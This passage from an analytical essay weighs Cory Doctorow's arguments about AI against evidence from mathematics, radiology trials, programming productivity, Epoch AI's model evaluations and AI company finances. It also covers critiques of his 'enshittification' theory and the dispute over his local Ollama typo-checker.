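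Experts also want more than a correct answer. Mathew told Roytburg that people could check the counterexample, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Buzzard said that when people try to get machines to pose new mathematical questions, the questions are boring, or obviously true or false.

In November, Doctorow (2026) wrote in *Separable* that the AI companies' recent achievements were "extremely flash demos" meant to keep investors' money coming. He said that mathematicians could assess the mathematical ones but non-mathematicians couldn't. He compared AI to the phonograph. Between 1915 and 1925, Thomas Edison toured America with a show in which audiences mistook a record player behind a curtain for live musicians. The audiences had never heard music without a performer, and once they had, they learned to hear the difference. Doctorow says chatbot prose likewise fooled many people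 at first but no longer does.

Doctorow may be right about prose, but a proof is no less correct when people learn to recognise it as a machine's work. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture disproves it regardless of who found it.

### Radiology

Doctorow's favourite example is radiology, where mistakes can kill people and a scan is harder to check than three points in a formula. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that computers would replace radiologists within five years, but they didn't. Knowable Magazine reports that the number of radiologists is growing and will probably rise by at least 26% over the next three decades, even though AI now matches or exceeds their performance. By 2025 American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, yet Understanding AI's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* found that demand for human radiologists was higher than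 ever.

This weakens Miessler's prediction more than Doctorow's. Doctorow was describing what AI companies want to sell, not saying that radiologists would end up as reverse centaurs, since he told Democracy Now! in June 2026 that they are in short supply and have a lot of market power. The customer he imagines seems to exist. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, as saying "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment", but argues that AI isn't ready to replace them on any meaningful scale.

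The best evidence comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, which Gommers and colleagues reported in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, an AI rated the risk in each scan and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the scans, and two read the riskiest.

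Screening with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and produced no more false alarms. Women in the AI group also had 12% fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, though that difference could have been due to chance. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

The Swedish clinics found more tumours with much less work, and a radiologist still looked at every scan. They resemble neither of Doctorow's two hospitals, the one that pays extra for a second opinion and the one that fires nine in ten radiologists. This result counts against his assumption that better care has to cost more. It doesn't show that a hospital could fire nine in ten radiologists, because the AI mostly replaced the second reader, whom many countries don't use.

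### Programming and research

Programming seems an easier case for AI, since programmers can run code to see whether it works. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes each developer proposed did double, and the share the firm later reversed didn't rise. That is hard to reconcile with Doctorow's view that AI code is full of hidden mistakes. But developers ordered to double a number can split their work into smaller pieces, and a firm only reverses the mistakes it notices.

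Writing more code also doesn't produce a proportional increase in finished software. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to a September 2026 MIT Sloan article, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Downloads didn't rise in proportion either. Somebody still has to decide what to build, review it and persuade people to use it. A 30% rise in releases would be an excellent result for most office software, but it falls well short of replacing programmers.

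AI models do worse at work that is hard to check. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November 2026, the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level on one task, analysing a data centre.

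The models tended to stop at their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also favoured their own output over better work by people, which is close to what Doctorow means by a lack of discernment. The test used one organisation's tasks, and the next models may do better. But Miessler's claim that most jobs are going away depends on software that can do whole jobs, which the best models available couldn't do in this test.

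### Losing the skill to check

If experts have to check AI's work, it matters whether using AI makes them worse at their jobs. Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had started using AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one growth fell from 28.4% before the clinics introduced AI to 22.4% afterward.

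The study wasn't a randomised trial, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the fall. It also doesn't show that patients were worse off overall, since doctors may find more growths when the AI is on. But Doctorow would expect this result, and the fall would matter a great deal if the AI failed or its seller went bankrupt.

Training new experts may be a bigger problem. Doctorow (2026) summed up *Personal computing* by granting that "vibe coding fixes all the things" and then asking where new developers of free software will come from. (Vibe coding means describing a program to an AI and letting it write the code.) Miessler wants people to learn AI as a fundamental new skill. If using it well takes discernment, they will also need the old skills but may have fewer chances to practise them.

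### A useful technology can still be a bubble

Doctorow doesn't think his case depends on test results. In *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, an episode of the Lawfare podcast (Rozenshtein, Klonick and colleagues, 2026), he said that the investment bubble and the new working arrangements matter more than what the technology can do. He is right to separate these issues from the technology's abilities. The internet was as useful as its admirers said, but the Nasdaq share index still lost more than three-quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002. Amazon's shares fell by over 90%, and the company went on to dominate online shopping.

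So AI could be useful and still ruin its investors. But its usefulness and their returns are somewhat related, because Doctorow attributes the bubble to investors paying for software that is meant to replace workers and can't. The more work AI does well, the more its sellers can charge and the less the spending looks like a mistake.

The clearest figures come from Anthropic, which had to disclose its finances to sell shares to the public. Fortune reported in November 2026, in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, that the company's revenue for the quarter was $17 billion, about twelve times what it had been a year earlier. In 2023 Doctorow doubted that customers would pay enough to keep the biggest models running, and it is now clear that they will pay a lot.

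Whether they will pay enough is less clear. Quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from about 144% to about 47%, and a small operating profit turned into an operating loss of $567 million, which the company blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes. The operating loss was about 3% of revenue, which is not alarming for a company growing this fast, but Anthropic has also committed to spend roughly $895 billion in future, mostly on computing and infrastructure, and that is alarming. It equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so the company has to keep growing very quickly to pay for it.

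On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web. In *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, Reuters listed investors' worries about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres. An index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported. These are big falls, but much smaller than those of 2000 to 2002, and shares sometimes recover from such falls within months.

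A deeper crash would confirm that investors had paid too much, but not that AI can't do the work, just as the dot-com crash didn't show that people didn't want to shop online. Confirming that AI can't do the work would require companies that had replaced workers with AI to start hiring them back because the software had failed, not because its price had gone up. Doctorow would be wrong about the bubble if the AI companies met their spending commitments from customer revenue, year after year, and their investors made a decent return.

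## Objections to "enshittification" and to his own use of AI

Doctorow was known for the word "enshittification" well before his book on AI. He first used it in 2022, in a bad-tempered complaint about Tripadvisor, and built a theory around it a few months later. The American Dialect Society named it word of the year for 2023. Some critics dislike how loosely people now use it, and others doubt that the theory describes anything new. In February 2026 a blogger used the word against Doctorow because of a program he runs on his laptop.

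### The three stages

Doctorow told The Nerve that enshittification has two parts, a description of how platforms decay and a theory about why. A platform here is a company that connects two groups of people, such as shoppers and sellers. He set out the stages in an October 2025 radio interview, WNYC Studios' *It's Not Just You*. Amazon is one of the main examples in his 2025 book *Enshittification*, and Current Affairs' *Why the Internet is Turning to Shit*, a review of the book, retells its history:

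- At first Amazon was good to shoppers. It used investors' money to sell goods below cost, subsidise shipping and accept returns without questions. Competitors closed, and from 2005 Prime subscriptions gave shoppers a reason to stay.
- Then it favoured sellers at the shoppers' expense. Sellers could pay to appear at the top of the search results, so the item a shopper wanted might be on the second page.
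- Once the sellers depended on Amazon too, it squeezed them for its own benefit. Its fees now take 45 to 51 cents of every dollar they earn. It also copies popular products and buries the originals.

Kevin Crane, who reviewed the book for the socialist site Counterfire, adds that Amazon bars these sellers from charging less elsewhere, so shoppers pay for Amazon's fees even when they buy from another shop.

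Doctorow thinks the owners are no greedier than they were, but have lost four restraints: competitors, regulators, skilled workers who refused to spoil their own products, and users who could modify the technology or take their data elsewhere. When Facebook wanted MySpace's users, for example, it gave them a bot that copied their MySpace messages into Facebook and sent the replies back, so they could move without losing touch with their friends. He told WNYC Studios that anyone who offered Facebook's users such a bot today would face copyright, patent and trademark claims.

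### Loose use

The sociologist Mark Carrigan, in *The enshittification of enshittification*, complains that "enshittification" has lost its precise meaning as an explanation of how a service went bad, and now usually means only that something has gone bad. He admits that his own title misuses the word.

The reviewer for Compact calls the book courageous and devastating but faults Doctorow for giving readers "explicit permission to use this word in a loose sense". The reviewer finds it jarring that a book that attacks companies for degrading everyday life encourages people to degrade the English language too.

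In a Berlin lecture that he posted on Pluralistic in January 2024, Doctorow told people to use "enshittification" however they liked, then offered a technical definition to anyone who wanted one. *Dirty words are politically potent*, an October 2024 post, gives his reasons. If ten million people use the word loosely and a tenth of them look up the theory, he argued, a million people have joined a debate that used to belong to specialists. He thought the only way to keep the meaning exact was to confine the word to "a small group of largely irrelevant insiders".

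He also said that when he first used the word, without the theory, it amused people for less than a day, and that his two decades of writing about the same problems without a rude word had attracted far less attention. This is decent evidence that the joke and the theory spread well together, but it doesn't show that people who pick up the joke go on to read the theory. The figure of a tenth is only an illustration.

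Some people who encounter the word do go on to learn the theory. Bellamy (2026), who hadn't followed Doctorow closely for a couple of decades, reviewed a sold-out talk in Sydney in *Cory Doctorow*. He came away explaining the three stages and remarking that the idea is more precise than the word suggests. But Merriam-Webster's definition, as quoted by Current Affairs, is "the degradation in the quality and experience of online platforms over time". It leaves out how the degradation happens, which is what Carrigan finds missing.

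Doctorow concedes Carrigan's point but says the loss of precision is worth it. He is probably right, because anyone who needs the precise meaning can explain the stages in three sentences, as most of his reviewers do. Compact's objection is partly a matter of taste. Doctorow's permission can't have made much difference, since few people check with a word's inventor before using it.

Crane accepts a broad use of the word. He argues that nearly everything now depends on the internet, so it is fair to say that enshittification has spread to most products, services and life experiences.

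### Whether it is just capitalism

Left-wing reviewers mostly accept the stages of enshittification but think Doctorow draws the wrong conclusions from them. Crane objects to the term "technofeudalism", which Doctorow borrows from the economist Yanis Varoufakis to describe an economy where owners live more on rents than on profits. Crane argues that capitalism produces monopolies all the time, and that treating them as foreign to it tempts people to look for nicer capitalists. He also doubts that competition is a cure. Apple and Google compete, yet by Doctorow's own account they make their document formats incompatible to spite each other's customers.

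Current Affairs also wants a more radical remedy. Doctorow imagines chief executives yanking on a giant enshittification lever every morning. The lever used to be stuck, and he wants to jam it again with competition, regulation and stronger unions. The reviewer asks why there should be an executive with a lever at all, and suggests publicly owned services, such as a national search engine without advertising.

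The New Republic's *How Much Worse Could the Internet Get?* questions whether the pattern Doctorow calls "enshittification" is new. Subprime lenders attracted borrowers with good terms and then raised the rates. Columbia House, a mail-order club, sent people items and charged for any they didn't return.

The post about dirty words defends only the vocabulary, so it doesn't answer these objections. Doctorow (2024) answers them better in *No One Is the Enshittifier of Their Own Story*, a *Locus* column. He grants that coal bosses would have loved to change everyone's pay from moment to moment, but says they couldn't hire enough clerks. Software can do it easily, and he calls this "twiddling". In an example from the book, retold in The New Republic, Uber offers more money to drivers who are choosy about rides, then gradually lowers their pay once they become less choosy. An app can prepare a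 new unpleasant surprise for each driver several times a day, whereas a subprime lender had to write its surprise into a contract.

Twiddling suggests that the methods are new, even if the motive is old. Whether Doctorow's remedies would work depends on whether the old restraints ever worked. The New Republic notes that Google faced scrutiny for monopolistic practices even when its search engine was at its best. But IBM dropped some of its worst practices after a twelve-year antitrust case, which helped Microsoft and Apple get started, although the government failed to break IBM up.

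Crane's best evidence is Wikipedia, which the book barely mentions. Wikipedia has no shareholders and is one of the few major websites that haven't decayed. A single website can't prove that profit is the root of the problem, but anyone explaining why platforms decay ought to discuss Wikipedia.

### Whether the word fits AI

Doctorow's theory of enshittification requires a platform to be good before it goes bad. In November 2025, James Ball interviewed him at Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, for The New World's *Cory Doctorow, the gatecrasher at the AI party*. Asked whether AI was more of the same, Doctorow said no, explaining that enshittification was about "something that's real, and AI is fake". He called AI "moderately useful tools" that companies were selling as a supernatural being. A month earlier, he had told WNYC Studios that enshittification happens to a service that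 works, whereas AI was "just a bunch of flashy demos".

But a moderately useful tool is still real, and a chatbot subscription is a real service that its owner can make worse, whatever the owner says about superintelligence. The title of Doctorow's September 2026 post, *LLMs are real, AI is fake*, is clearer than what he said in Lisbon because it separates the software from the conscious being that is supposed to emerge from it.

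In the WNYC interview, Doctorow was sure that companies would abuse "routers", programs that can turn one question into 20 queries to different models, each of which costs money. The customer can't see how the router divided the question and learns the price only afterwards.

Doctorow has also used the word in connection with AI. In July 2026, he wrote in *Discernment* that chatbots had pushed Microsoft Word from "annoying" into "enshittening", with about one good suggestion for every hundred bad ones. In this case AI spoils an older product that used to work, so the remark is compatible with what he said in Lisbon.

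Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site, uses "enshittification" in the headline of an article about exaggerated sales claims and the AI bubble, but never applies the stages to AI. Asimov's Addendum's *Are LLMs the Best That They Will Ever Be?* keeps closer to Doctorow's definition. It imagines a chatbot that cuts the clicks shoppers need to find a product from 14 to two, which would threaten the $60 billion or more that Amazon earns from sellers' advertising. Incumbents could try to keep such chatbots out, make chatbots earn as much as the advertising did, or build better products, and the article names more enshittification as one option.

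UMass Amherst (2025) summarises a related argument by the internet scholar Ethan Zuckerman, who warned in a Prospect column that chatbots may get worse, as search engines did.

By the three stages of enshittification, chatbots look like a platform near the beginning. Investors have paid for much of the service, many people like it, and when Doctorow spoke to WNYC, his interviewer noted that OpenAI was already introducing advertiser-friendly products. Lock-in is still weak, because people who dislike one chatbot can switch to another within a minute without persuading their friends to come along. That could change if a chatbot holds years of someone's conversations and can't export them. "Not yet" would therefore be a better answer than "AI is fake" to the question of whether chatbots have been enshittified.

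### The typo-checker

A local model, which runs on the user's own computer, should be safer from this kind of decay, because no company can alter the file after the user downloads it. Doctorow uses one, and in February 2026 this started an argument with people who think nobody should use LLMs.

In *Six years of Pluralistic*, an anniversary post, Doctorow wrote that he reformats each blog post by hand for several sites, and estimated that a mistake takes ten times as long to fix at every later step. So he first runs the text through Ollama, an open-source program for running language models on a personal computer, with the instruction "find typos". It finds three or four in each post, including wrong words that are correctly spelled, as in "of top of everything else". About half of the errors it reports are false alarms.

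Doctorow expected complaints and answered them in the same post. He wrote that people who reject LLMs because of their sinful origins had fallen into "purity culture", which reduces politics to careful shopping. His examples of other technologies with such origins were the transistor, whose Nobel Prize-winning co-inventor William Shockley was a racist, and satellites, which were launched on a descendant of a rocket that slaves had built for the Nazis. He thought refusing to run an LLM on a laptop out of dislike for Sam Altman was as foolish as refusing antibody treatment because the biologist James Watson was a racist. He would rather take a technology away from its bad owners and make free versions of it.

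A German technology critic who writes as tante replied within days, in an essay called *Acting ethically in an imperfect world*. Hong (2026), in *Acting materialistically in an imperfect world*, summarises its main charge, which is that Doctorow had attacked a strawman. Critics of LLMs object to these things:

- the electricity and water that the systems consume
- the collection of training data without consent
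- the exploitation of workers in poor countries who label the data
- the damage to shared knowledge, including open-source software

In a passage that Hähnel quotes, tante concedes that many of these criticisms probably wouldn't apply very strongly to Doctorow's own use.

tante is right about the strawman. Shockley is dead, and giving up transistors would undo nothing he did, whereas the critics are describing harm that continues today. Doctorow's remark about shopping is a better argument, because it applies to present harm too. One person who gives up a typo-checker saves practically no water, while a law on data centres might save a lot. But that only shows that personal refusal isn't enough. Somebody can refuse the software and campaign for the law as well.

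According to Hong, tante also accused Doctorow of a double standard. In the anniversary post, Doctorow says he won't open an account on the social network Bluesky because signing up would permanently bind him to terms he considers dangerous. He plans to join from his own server instead. This fits his advice to seize technology, since he rejects the company's terms but keeps the tool. But he is still going without something useful on principle, and he doesn't call that purity culture.

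Hong accepts both of tante's charges but rejects the conclusion, arguing that both writers judge the technology morally when they should ask who owns it, whose labour maintains it and whether that can change. Hong, whose first language is Korean, also had trouble reading tante's essay, and conventional machine translation loses too much of a subtle argument. tante's site appears to serve garbage to programs that collect text for LLMs, so Hong copied the essay by hand and gave it to an LLM. Hong would lose much more by refusing LLMs than a fluent reader of English would.

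The blogger frosay also defends personal use of AI, arguing that phones and computers depend on exploited workers too, and that most people who refuse AI own both. Frosay thinks that scolding friends for using a chatbot alienates them. Hähnel notes that most people use the big companies' models rather than a small one on a laptop. Even a complete defence of Doctorow's typo-checker would therefore barely apply to how most people use AI.

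### The open letter about Ollama

Brennan Kenneth Brown, a Canadian blogger who admires Doctorow, published *An Open Letter to Cory Doctorow* on brennan.day on 23 February. Brown argues that Ollama is itself "part of the enshittification". Ollama relies on llama.cpp, an older open-source program, to run models. Brown says that for more than a year Ollama's releases left out the copyright notices that llama.cpp's licence requires. Ollama's venture-backed developers also made their own version of the underlying engine, which Brown says runs 20 to 30% slower than llama.cpp, doesn't work with standard model files, and packages models in a proprietary way.

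Doctorow's own definition of enshittification doesn't quite cover this. Ollama has no business customers to favour and then exploit, and a user who dislikes it can switch to llama.cpp. Investors' money and a proprietary format could be the start of lock-in, but so far Brown is using the word loosely, which Doctorow can hardly object to. The criticism is still valid without the word, because Doctorow tells people to make free and open versions of technology, so it matters whether the program he recommends treats other open-source developers fairly.

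Brown is less convincing in saying that any text editor can already catch typos. An ordinary spellchecker accepts "of top of everything else" because every word in it is a real word. Brown also cites an MIT study in which people who wrote essays with ChatGPT's help showed less brain activity, but Doctorow writes his own essays and asks the software only to find mistakes.

Brown and tante object mainly to Doctorow's dismissing other people's reasons, and neither demands that he stop using AI. Brown says it would be "fine, and honest" for him to admit serious harms and say he had weighed them against his use. Hähnel quotes a similar statement that tante would apparently have accepted, in which the user acknowledges the criticisms, chooses a small model and checks its results.

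### His answers in July 2026

Doctorow returned to the subject in *Discernment*, the post where he argues that only experts can use chatbots safely. He didn't name tante or Brown. He described a "reactionary group of strangers" who kept telling him he was a bad person and switched to a new objection whenever he answered one.

Doctorow has good answers to objections about what his AI typo-checker does on his laptop. When people said he was burning down the planet, he replied that the program uses no more carbon than blurring a picture in an image editor. He answered privacy worries with network logs in which the program sent and received nothing. Others said it would make him a worse writer, so he posted an essay from before and after the corrections. He added that he has written more than 30 books and has been overruling spellcheckers since he learned to type.

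Doctorow's replies don't address how the model he uses to check his essays was made. Training a model takes far more computing than checking an essay, and its makers may have underpaid the people who labeled the data. Doctorow hasn't said which model he uses, so nobody can check how its makers behaved. He could reply that the training is over and that one more free download adds almost nothing to the harm. That would be reasonable, but he would first have to acknowledge the harm, and *Discernment* mentions neither the energy used in training nor the workers.

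Doctorow does answer the complaint about scraping, arguing that if it were wrong to copy published works in order to analyse them, then search engines, the Internet Archive and the *Oxford English Dictionary* would be wrong too. This works against anyone who objects to all such copying. But Brown complained that generative AI often gives no credit and rarely asks permission, whereas a search engine links to the page it found, the Archive shows the page itself, and the dictionary names the source of each quotation. The complaint matters little for a program that looks for missing full stops, but much more for the chatbots most people use.

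There is no record of Doctorow replying to Brown, and *Discernment* doesn't mention Ollama's licensing. The licensing complaint should be the easiest for him to address, because he could switch to llama.cpp. If Brown is right about the speed, that would also make his typo checks faster.
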